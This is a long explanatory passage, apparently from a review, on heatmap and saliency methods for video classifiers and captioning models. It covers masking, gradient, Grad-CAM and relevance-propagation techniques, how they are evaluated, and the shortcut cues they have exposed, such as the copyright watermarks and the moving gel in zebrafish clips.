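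Redundancy like this is probably more common in backgrounds than in people. A kitchen may have a stove, tiles, a sink and a row of pans, each of which identifies it as a kitchen, but often only one cook. Hiding one region at a time could therefore make a model seem to rely on the person even when it relies on the kitchen, because its answer wouldn't change until the whole kitchen was hidden.

### When the word comes from sentence habit

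Now suppose the decoder would begin almost any caption with "A woman". The probability of those words is 0.82 with both the pans and the person visible, 0.81 with only the pans, 0.79 with only the person, and 0.78 with neither, so nothing in the clip affects it much.

| | Shortcut: pans | Shortcut: person | Habit: pans | Habit: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from this region alone | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
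| Caption-guided loss | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Caption-guided score after scaling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE score | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| RISE score after correction | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The scaled scores are identical, so both caption-guided heatmaps show red pans and a blue person. Ramanishka and colleagues noticed the same rescaling problem with the words "a" and "is", but here the result looks like a kitchen shortcut.

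Anyone who publishes such a heatmap should therefore report the unscaled values with it. For caption-guided saliency, these values are enough to reveal the difference, since losses of 0.21 and 0.24 are close. For RISE, readers also need the model's score when everything is hidden. The person's raw score is higher in the habit case (0.805) than in the shortcut case (0.65), but only because the decoder outputs "woman" more often regardless of its input.

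### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two ways to test a heatmap without asking people where the heat should be. They give the example of a classifier that labels a photo "car" because of the road. A heatmap that correctly marked the road would lose points in the pointing game, so they wanted a test that would score it highly.

The deletion test removes pixels from hottest to coldest and records the probability of the label after each step. If the heatmap is accurate, the probability falls quickly, and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the hottest pixels first. If the heatmap is accurate, the probability rises quickly, so a large area is better.

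Suppose the pans and the person each fill half of the invented clip. If a heatmap ranks the pans first, hiding them lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and then hiding the person lowers it to 0.35, so the area under the curve is 0.51. If a heatmap ranks the person first, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and then to 0.35, and the area is 0.74. In the insertion test the two areas swap, and the heatmap that ranks the pans first gets the better score of 0.74.

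The two tests hide pixels differently. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set the pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they avoid a plain background because an oval piece of the photo on it might look like a balloon.

These are their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The comparison also includes Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal activity, and a method that slides one patch over the photo.

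| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE did best in every column, although its lead over LIME in the VGG16 deletion test is tiny. It also had the advantage of using four to eight times as many masked images as LIME, which Petsiuk and colleagues ran at its default of 1,000. Even so, random sampling left some RISE maps noisy, with warm patches in the background. These patches could be mistaken for background shortcuts, so running RISE twice with different masks is a sensible check before trusting a small hot spot.

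### What changes for video

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE only on photographs and left video for future work. If a mask hides the pans in one frame of a clip, the network can usually detect them in the next frame, so the probability of "woman" may hardly change. A video mask therefore has to hide a region across several frames.

REVEX, the framework by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, adapts six masking methods to video, including LIME and RISE. The simplest approach divides the clip into blocks, each covering one patch of the frame for several frames. In a cooking video, a pan can leave its block when the cook lifts it or the camera moves. The mask can instead follow the pan using optical flow, an estimate of motion between frames. But this works badly for objects that are absent from the first frame. Also, a region that spans the whole clip gets the same score in every frame, so the map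 can't show when the pan mattered.

A video has many more regions to hide than a photo. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 cells on a photo and 392 on a clip divided into eight time blocks. More regions generally need more masked samples, and each sample requires running a video network, which takes longer than running an image network. Using larger blocks saves time but makes the map blurrier.

The heatmap also depends on the filler that replaces the hidden part. RISE uses black, LIME uses the average colour of the hidden patch, and many video methods use blur. Black rectangles are unlike anything in the training videos, so the network may react to the rectangles themselves. Blur is less disruptive, but it keeps the colours. If a classifier recognises swimming from the blue of the pool, blurring the water will barely change its output, and the heatmap could miss that shortcut. Filling with the average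 colour has the same problem. It therefore seems wise to repeat the test with a filler that removes colour, at least when colour is a plausible cue.

RISE's advantage over LIME didn't carry over to video in these experiments. The video version of LIME did best in the deletion and insertion tests, with deletion scores up to 31% lower and insertion scores up to 30% higher than the other methods, depending on the method and the network. The video version of RISE did best on average drop, which measures how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the highlighted regions. No method was good at finding the regions people had marked, with accuracy in the pointing game reaching 53% at most.

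### Searching for the best mask

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, search for one good mask instead of averaging thousands of random ones. Their method, STEP, gets a budget, such as 10% of the pixels in the clip. It looks for the 10% that, when left sharp while everything else is blurred, gives the label the highest probability:

$$M_v = \underset{\text{area}(M) = v}{\arg\max}\; \Phi_c(M \otimes X).$$

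$X$ is the clip, $v$ is the budget, $M \otimes X$ is the clip with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\Phi_c$ is the network's probability for label $c$. The search improves the mask in small steps, using the gradient, which shows how each change to the mask would affect the probability. The method works for different kinds of video network but needs gradients, so someone who can only send clips to a model and get labels back couldn't use it in its current form.

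Without further constraints, the search gives large areas to some frames and almost nothing to others. The evidence for an action usually lasts for a while, so Li and colleagues want the sharp region to form a tube that changes gradually over time. They slide a small ellipsoid, spanning both space and time, through the clip and favour masks whose sharp pixels fill it. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020), also smoothed the masks this way. In the later tests, on clips of 24 actions from the UCF101 collection, smoothing raised one network's insertion score from 0.76 to 0.81.

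STEP exposed background cues. The probability of the correct label could be high with only 5% of the clip left sharp, and that 5% wasn't always on the person. For basketball, it could be on the backboard.

This shows that the backboard can be enough for the network to predict the label, but not that the network ignores the player. Suppose that in the invented clip, the network gave "woman" a probability of 0.84 from the person alone, compared with 0.85 from the pans. If the budget covered only one region, STEP would still keep the pans and blur the person completely. Comparing several budgets helps because the person should appear once the budget covers both regions.

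BOREx, by Kikuchi and colleagues, starts with a rough heatmap from another method and improves it by testing boxes in places that look important or uncertain. For each box, it takes the score with only the box visible and subtracts the score with the box hidden. For the pans this is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, and for the person it is −0.45. The negative number means only that the rest of the clip supported "woman" better than the person did. The person still supported the word slightly, since adding the person to the pans raised the probability by 0.05.

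The BOREx paper tested the method on a video classifier trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of 400 human actions. BOREx improved existing heatmaps on some measures, but the paper could not show a gain in the insertion test. It attributes this to the shape of the masks. Each mask is a box that stays in one place for several frames, so a moving object will move out of it. BOREx would therefore suit pans on a stove better than a cook walking around them, which could bias a comparison of how much the classifier relies on each.

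Smoothing can also hide a shortcut. *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) filters some of the fine detail out of the gradients so that the mask stays on the same person or object over time. In one example, the unfiltered mask includes parts of the background as well as some of the person's movement, and the classifier gives the label a probability of 1.0 based on what remains visible. The filtered mask is easier to read, but the probability drops to 0.85. The unfiltered mask may therefore be more useful for finding background shortcuts.

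Lin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Their filtered masks did well on average, and one network still classified 73.4% of the masked clips correctly, against 67.1% with STEP. However, they score heatmaps partly by their overlap with boxes around the person or object, so a map that correctly marked the background would score badly on that measure.

### Disagreement over the tests

When Li and colleagues ran the deletion test on video, random heatmaps did better than Grad-CAM's. After they deleted the 20% of pixels that each map ranked highest, the network's confidence fell further with the random map, even though that version of the clip was still easy for a person to recognise, and easier than the Grad-CAM version. They think that scattered holes disturb the network even when they remove nothing important, so they stopped using deletion and compared methods by insertion.

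On that test, STEP scored 0.80 on the UCF101 clips, Grad-CAM 0.74, and random maps 0.21. On Something-Something V2, where people handle objects and the labels depend on movement, Grad-CAM beat STEP with the same network, 0.54 to 0.39.

In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) prefer the deletion test to the insertion test. They argue that insertion favours methods that mark large areas, because the extra pixels keep the label's probability high for more of the test. Their own method marks small areas and does best on most deletion scores, but not on insertion.

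Both objections seem reasonable, and each team preferred a test on which its own method does well. In their tests, Li and colleagues replace deleted pixels with the average of the training data, while Vasu and colleagues blur them. Blurring may cause less of the disturbance that made random maps look good. It would be safest to report both scores, along with a random map and the size of the highlighted area.

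### Video transformers and language models

The heatmaps described so far don't show whether the network needed what was visible in a hot region or how it moved. Vasu and colleagues also separate these, using two masks. An appearance mask blurs regions of the picture, and a motion mask freezes the action by replacing a frame with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps. If a clip of somebody swimming gets the same label after every frame has been replaced with a copy of one frame, the classifier didn't need the swimming movement.

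They tested this on a convolutional network and on TimeSformer, a video transformer. Transformers divide the frames into patches that exchange information, so one patch can affect how the network processes another far away. Masking the input also works for transformers because it doesn't depend on how the layers are arranged. On first-person kitchen videos, the deletion score for TimeSformer's appearance masks was 0.08, compared with 0.17 for STEP.

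Their masks kept about 10% of the pixels sharp in that test, while STEP's kept 73%. Li and colleagues gave STEP budgets of 5% to 20% in their own experiments, so a smaller budget might have produced tidier masks here too.

In a clip that the convolutional network labelled "pour water", the motion mask kept two of the eight frames, both showing a hand operating the tap above a pot. The appearance mask covered the tap, the pot and the hand. For clips labelled "wash", the motion mask kept less than one frame on average, yet the classifier's confidence stayed at about 90%. Vasu and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise "wash" from still images, a possible shortcut that should be tested by changing the videos.

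A still cue isn't necessarily a background shortcut like the one in the kitchen story, because it could be a pair of soapy hands rather than the sink. Also, one mask is supposed to explain the noun and the other the verb in labels such as "pour water", but the noun and verb scores each influenced both masks to a similar degree.

The method takes 11.7 seconds per clip on the convolutional network, about the same as STEP, or roughly 2 seconds per clip when it processes eight together. At the faster speed, a thousand clips take a little over half an hour, so it is practical to look for patterns across a whole test set, as in the analysis of "wash", instead of relying on a few striking heatmaps.

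Video language models, which describe clips or answer questions about them in ordinary sentences, are closer to Saenko's captioning models but much larger. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) proposes a method for video language models that analyse faces. The method looks for the moment that mattered most to the prediction, then the region, and then masks that evidence to check whether the prediction needed it. The map of regions itself comes from the model's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different patches.

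The method finds the important moment by measuring the model's score for a label minus its score for the strongest competing label. The same subtraction would be useful for "woman". Hiding the cook may make "woman" less probable simply because the model becomes less likely to mention a person at all. A heatmap of the probability of "woman" would then mark the cook, even if nothing about the cook favoured "woman" over "man". Subtracting the score for "man" would remove most of this effect.

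*When, Where, and Why* counts an explanation as faithful if disturbing the evidence it identifies changes the prediction more than disturbing random evidence does. This test is fairly easy to pass. In a kitchen clip, the random evidence may be blank wall, and disturbing almost any pan would change the prediction more. A harder test would compare the effect of disturbing the pans with that of disturbing the person.

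## Heatmaps made from gradients and activations, and what they exposed in video models

Masking works on any model that returns a score, but explaining one picture can take thousands of runs. Someone with access to the network's internal values can usually make a heatmap from a forward pass, which computes the score, and a backward pass, which traces it back through the layers towards the pixels. This is fast enough to examine hundreds of videos, and researchers have found several shortcuts that way.

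### Plain gradients

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label. The gradient of that score with respect to a pixel measures how quickly the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, square the gradient to get a heatmap for a clip:

$$S_{p,t} = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,t}}\right)^2,$$

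where $f$ is the score and $x_{p,t}$ is the value of pixel $p$ in frame $t$.

The map shows what would change the score, which isn't always what produced it. Suppose a network computes its score for "woman" as

$$y = 2 \times \text{metal} + 5 \times \text{apron},$$

and a clip contains a lot of metal (3) and a barely visible apron (0.2). The score is 7, and the metal contributes 6 of it. But the gradients are 2 for metal and 5 for the apron, so the map highlights the apron. Squaring makes this worse, with 4 against 25.

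Gradient maps also differ too little between labels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that a refined gradient method produces almost the same map for a cat and a dog in one photo. If the maps for "woman" and "man" were just as similar, we couldn't use them to explain why a captioning model chose one word over the other.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the features in a late layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer contains many feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. In VGG16 the grid is 14 × 14. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the label $c$, by averaging the gradients of the label's score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

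$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

The last step is to stretch the small grid to the size of the picture.

Suppose a grid has four positions and two features, one for shiny metal and one for beards. The gradients of the "woman" score for the metal feature are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. The gradients for the beard feature average −0.2.

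| | Pans | Wall | Stove | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal feature | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Beard feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 × metal − 0.2 × beard | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Grad-CAM for "woman" | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The map correctly marks the pans and the stove. But it gives the man the same value as the wall, although his beard lowered the score for "woman" and the wall had no effect. So a Grad-CAM map for "woman" that is blank on a man could mean either that he had no effect on the score or that he lowered it but the pans raised it more. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients. In this example, it would give the man 0.6 and everything else 0, showing that he lowered the score.

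Grad-CAM uses a ReLU because it helps the heatmap locate the labelled object. Without it, the localization error on ImageNet rose from about 60% to 75%. This is a good reason to keep the ReLU for finding the object, but not for learning how the model used it.

Grad-CAM can explain either a label or a word in a caption. For one photo, the map for a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza highlighted both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption didn't mention. Grad-CAM's maps agree only loosely with those made by masking patches of the image. Over 2,510 photos, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.168 for the refined gradient method.

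### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself among the inputs. It starts with the whole score at the output, and each unit passes its share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j,$$

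where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to it. In the metal and apron example, the contributions are 6 and 1, so the metal gets 6 of the 7 points and the apron gets 1. The metal's 6 points then pass down to the pixels that activated the metal feature. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

Several studies of video use deep Taylor decomposition, a closely related method that mostly follows positive contributions.

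A relevance map can add up to the score and still be wrong. If the score is 7, we could spread 7 points over the pixels at random and they would still add up to 7. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) note in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that the method's inventors acknowledged this. They also report other researchers' objection that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different relevance maps, because the rule depends on each network's structure.

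### From a picture to a clip

The simplest way to explain a classifier's label for a clip is to treat each frame as a separate photo, but this ignores the order of the frames. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of picking up an object and putting it down. The frames of one action are roughly those of the other in reverse, so frame-by-frame heatmaps would be the same for both actions, just in the opposite order, and couldn't show what distinguishes the two labels.

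A 3D convolutional network avoids this by processing the frames as a block. Its convolutions slide a small cube over the stack of frames, rather than a small square over a single image, and so respond to patterns that extend over time. Gradients and relevance propagation work as they do for images, giving a score for every pixel in every frame. For Grad-CAM, the feature maps gain a time dimension, so we average the gradients over time as well as position.

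Heatmap methods need more adaptation for video transformers. Attention rollout follows a transformer's attention weights through its layers. *Emoception* (2026), which detects changes in players' excitement from video-game footage, classes this method as label-independent, so it would give the same map for a clip whether we asked about "woman" or "man". *Emoception* combined attention with gradients because full relevance propagation was too computationally demanding on its video transformer.

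Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerLens*, take a similar approach for models that recognise events in football broadcasts. In each layer they multiply the attention weights $A$ by the gradients of the label's score $f$, keep the positive results, and average over the layer's parallel sets of weights, or heads:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A} \odot A\right).$$

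Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The product is large where one patch passed information to another and that transfer raised the score. A table $R$ records how relevant each patch is to every other. At the start, each patch is relevant only to itself, and every layer then updates $R$ with $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$.

The football models also pass information between frames, so Elsharkawi and colleagues keep a second set of tables for time and use it to compute one weight per frame. They first rescale every frame's map to run from 0 to 1, which gives even a nearly flat map a bright spot, as in caption-guided saliency. They then multiply each map by its frame's weight.

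### Separating appearance from movement

Like most masking methods, these maps don't separate appearance from movement. Vasu and colleagues use the label "put down plate" to explain why the difference matters. A classifier that relies on the plate will fail when a hand covers it, and one that relies on the downward movement will fail when somebody lowers something else.

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) separate spatial from temporal relevance in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*. They repeat one frame until it fills a 16-frame clip, make a relevance map for this frozen clip, and subtract it from that frame's map in the real clip. The difference should be the relevance of the movement. They repeat the frame rather than fill the rest of the clip with black because a sudden cut to black would look like movement.

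They tested this with a 3D convolutional network trained on UCF101. In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene, especially edges. After the subtraction, the positive relevance was on his head and torso, mainly at the top and bottom of each pull-up. The background, the metal frame and the video's watermark had negative relevance, which suggests that the network used them for their appearance. In a clip of a tennis serve, the ball and the player's upper body were hard to distinguish from the lawn and a building in the original map, but they remained after the subtraction.

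The network labelled four different frozen frames "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and, twice, "clean and jerk". Although the original map marked the bar and the background as relevant, they were apparently not enough for the network to predict "pull-ups" without the movement. However, the network was trained on moving clips, so using a completely still clip may have caused the errors for other reasons.

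Hiley and colleagues call their method an approximation. The two parts don't add up to the original relevance, and the frozen frames sometimes had more relevance for "pull-ups" when the network had chosen another label. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a later method that makes a single relevance map and then separates the two parts. This method is fast enough to use while developing a model. It indicated that a 3D convolutional network depended heavily on the surroundings, and the other explanation methods in the comparison gave the same result.

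Some separation methods assume part of what they are meant to find. The masks from Vasu and colleagues normally use a classifier's separate scores for nouns and verbs. Something-Something V2 doesn't separate nouns from verbs, so on that dataset the method favours frames with a lot of movement. The resulting masks correlated only moderately with the amount of movement (0.37), but this preference still makes a mask that marks a high-movement frame weaker evidence that the classifier needed that frame.

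### Cues that researchers tested

The best-known shortcut found with relevance maps comes from still photos. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network and an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. Both did well on horses. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright notice naming their source.

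When they cut the notice out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

Breier and Onken (2019), in *Analysis of Video Feature Learning in Two-Stream CNNs*, found a similar cue in videos of zebrafish larvae. Their network was trained to distinguish the tail movements of a fish pursuing prey from those of spontaneous swimming. The 1,214 short clips came from an earlier experiment and were filmed at 300 frames per second. One part of the network received a single frame, and the other received the optical flow between frames. They had already cropped out the head because the eyes would have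 revealed which behavior the clip showed.

Breier and Onken made deep Taylor maps and averaged them for each label. For spontaneous swimming, much of the relevance in the movement part of the network was in the top left corner, away from the tail. That corner contained agarose, a gel that held the fish's head still. The gel moved when the fish swam spontaneously, though too slightly for people to see, and stayed still when the fish pursued prey. Breier and Onken speculate that the original experimenters had tapped the dish to make the fish swim.

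To remove the cue, they painted white squares over the upper and lower left corners of every frame and trained the network again. The relevance in the new maps was entirely on the tail. Test accuracy hardly changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best network, both parts | 96.69% | 96.32% |
| Movement part alone | 96.60% | 95.81% |
| Single-frame part alone | 81.38% | 82.13% |

If the video files were of similar length, the test set contained about 190 of the original clips, so the overall drop of 0.37 points is less than one clip. This small drop shows that the tail was enough for the task, but not that the first network hardly used the gel. Measuring the network's reliance on the gel would require painting over the corners and running the first network without retraining it. The high accuracy before the correction couldn't have revealed the problem, because the gel moved in the test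 clips too.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but scored only 82% at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues followed up by changing the training data.

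A model that labelled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would get 85.5% of those training pictures right. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, it would get 50%. If the test set was even roughly balanced, the network that scored 82% must have used more than gender.

They added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per job the same. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. This is good evidence that the gender imbalance caused the problem. This shortcut differs from the pots and pans, though, because faces and hairstyles are on the person rather than in the background.

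Anders and colleagues used relevance maps to examine a 3D convolutional network trained on Sports-1M, a dataset of about a million YouTube videos of 487 sports. The network classified 16 frames at a time. Across 1,000 test videos, the first and last frames had more relevance than the middle ones, possibly because the network was compensating for the short clip. An untrained network with the same design showed the opposite pattern, so the effect came from training.

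They then took every second frame, so that the 16 input frames covered more of the video. The effect became weaker, and the share of videos with the correct sport among the network's top five answers rose by about 1 percentage point from 60%, without retraining. This finding reveals little about backgrounds. In one "tumbling" clip, the relevance was on the hands as they touched the trampoline and not on the trees behind, but this is a single example.

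### Cues seen only on the maps

There is much less evidence for the tennis-court case. Saha and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400 and published two maps for the label "playing tennis", one highlighting the moving rackets and the other highlighting the court but not the players. They present the second map as a limitation of Grad-CAM rather than a discovery about the network, and they didn't change the court or hide the players to see whether the model would still predict the label.

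Their next experiment tested whether the network's internal features responded to a person, a racket and a ball, using frozen and moving cut-outs of each. In the last layer, the moving versions mattered much more. This suggests that the network used movement to recognise tennis, but they didn't test its response to the court.

The heatmap may also have highlighted the tennis court because of its position in the frame. *Insights from Visual Cognition* (2026) made Grad-CAM maps for the same type of transformer and found a fixed pattern in the centre of the frame, which didn't follow moving objects or a moving camera. A tennis court often fills the centre of the frame, so a map with this pattern would highlight it whether or not the network needed it. The paper shows only a few scenes and uses the comparison to promote a competing network. Still, replacing the court with another surface would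 be a better test of whether the network needs the court than making more maps.

### From single maps to a count

A striking map may be an exception, so researchers need a way to summarise many of them. One option is to draw a box around the person and compute the share of heat inside it. Elsharkawi and colleagues use

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} E_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} E_{ij}},$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the heat at a pixel and $B_{ij}$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside.

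Elsharkawi and colleagues applied the method to 200 football clips showing 13 kinds of event. Annotators drew boxes on 2,209 frames, marking first the essential evidence, such as the player taking a throw-in, then a wider area with the players and the ball, and finally associated cues such as the referee's signal. Two specialised football models classified the events well, but neither had more than half of its heat inside even the loosest boxes. The researchers conclude that the models use shortcuts, but they base this on the heatmaps and did not test what happens when the supposed shortcut is absent.

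The share of heat inside the boxes also depends on their size. If a person fills 15% of the frame and gets 30% of the heat, most of the heat is on the background, but a pixel on the person has on average about 2.4 times as much heat as a background pixel. Players in a wide shot of a football pitch are tiny, so a share below 50% could still mean that the heat is very concentrated on them. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of a network that plays the video game Breakout. They divide the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average for the whole frame, which would give 2.0 for the person here. It seems best to report both the share and this ratio.

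Neither number would have revealed the bias in the doctor and nurse classifier, because its heatmaps already highlighted the person. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) instead sorts Grad-CAM maps for that task by whether they indicate bias, and derives several measures from the counts. One of these measures greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased model when the maps were imperfect. For example, if a tenth of the maps mark the face by mistake, a model that never uses the face will appear biased in a tenth of cases.

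Averaging the heatmaps worked for the zebrafish because the fish was in the same place in every clip. In cooking videos, the pans could be anywhere, so an average heatmap might be a blur.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar relevance maps so that a person can examine a few groups rather than thousands of maps. The method makes a relevance map for every picture with a given label, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups them with spectral clustering. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two of them indicates that the groups are well separated.

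For the older model's horse pictures, this gave four groups. The relevance was on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright notice in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The method split this one shortcut into two groups because the notice was in a different place on the shrunken map. Pans in cooking videos vary much more in position, so they might be scattered over many small groups that nobody would notice.

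The analysis also found a shortcut for the label "aeroplane" that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 labels by hand. In one cluster of pictures, the relevance was on the borders. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably.

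## Whether a heatmap shows what the model used

With the aeroplane photos, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding and so confirmed what the relevance maps had suggested. Often there is only the map. Suppose a captioning model describes a man chopping onions as "A woman is…", and the heatmap for "woman" is red on the pans. To conclude that the model infers gender from pans, we need four premises:

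1. The map depends on what the model learned in training.
2. The heat measures how much a region affected the word.
3. The cause was the pans, and not something else in the same part of the frame.
4. The model does the same in other videos.

A map can look equally convincing when any of these is false.

### Does the map depend on the trained model?

Pans have sharp outlines and shiny rims, so a simple edge filter would make them stand out in any kitchen clip without using a model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the output of such a filter looks strikingly like some heatmaps, and proposed two tests for telling the difference.

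One test replaces the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't show anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised an ImageNet classifier this way in 17 steps, starting at the output. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels for pictures of digits and clothes and trained small networks until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. They then compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

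Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too.

The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. This method averages the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, then multiplies the average by the pixel values. After several steps of randomisation, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values were scrambled. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remained because random gradients multiplied by a picture of a bird still look like a bird. A bright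 pan would stand out for the same reason, particularly if the software displays only absolute values.

Later work partly revised these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a photo contains a single bird, a good map should mark the bird's edges anyway, so the maps of a trained and a random network may look alike. The paper instead uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. In one example with two objects, the label depended on an espresso. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso when the network had been trained on this task and both objects when it hadn't,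 so this test gave no reason to prefer either method.

The espresso task also has a known right answer, which real videos usually lack. We could plant a cue in the kitchen videos in the same way, such as a small red square in every training clip captioned "woman". But the network might not use the square, so we would first have to add it to clips of men and check that the captions change. A map without heat on the square would count as a mistake only if they do. Even a method that finds the square every time might miss a real kitchen, where the evidence is spread over tiles, pans and a stove.

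### A map can pass the test and still mislead

The weight test is a low bar. A program that generated random noise from the network's weights would pass, because different weights would give different noise.

In a more realistic example, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026, *READ*) tested heatmaps for VideoMamba, a video classifier that isn't a transformer. It processes a clip's patches one at a time and keeps a running summary in which earlier patches gradually fade. The pass used for classification runs backwards through the clip, so the first frame is processed last and fades least.

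They compared Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, with integrated gradients, a version of relevance propagation called MambaLRP, and their own method, READ, which computes how much each patch contributed to the final summary. These are results for Something-Something V2:

| | Correlation with map from random weights | Clips where the first frame is hottest | Hottest point on a hand or object | Insertion score minus deletion score |
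|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 89.3% | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.217 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 35.7% | 0.90 | 0.474 |
| READ | 0.06 | 6.7% | 0.81 | 0.390 |
| Fixed spot in the centre | 1.00 | – | 0.70 | 0.100 |

All four methods pass the weight test easily. But Layer-CAM made the first of 16 frames the hottest in 89.3% of clips, compared with 6.2% by chance. On Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM did so in 86.7% of clips and READ did so in 28.0%. If a cooking clip opened with a shot of the pans before the cook appeared, Layer-CAM would probably highlight the pans regardless of what the network had used.

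They also made maps for 40 clips of pure noise, in which no frame has more content than another. With the Something-Something V2 network, MambaLRP's heat declined steadily from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72 between heat and frame position. For READ, the correlation was 0.07. With the Kinetics network, however, READ's correlation was −0.29, so it can also favor early frames regardless of their content.

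Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for the first frame as a flaw in the maps, but it could be partly correct, since a network in which the first frame fades least may depend on it more. When they removed and restored whole frames in order of heat on Something-Something V2, MambaLRP scored higher than READ (0.184 against 0.154), although it favoured the first frame about five times as often. Layer-CAM scored only 0.095, so its preference is more likely to be an artefact.

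### Does the heat measure the effect of the region?

Masking seems to guarantee this, except that the network may also react to the holes that masking leaves in the video.

In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and Kato report figures that suggest how much this could matter. They divided clips of ten actions into pieces, grouped similar pieces, and ranked the groups by importance to a 3D convolutional network. They then removed five groups from each of 480 test clips and ran the network on what was left.

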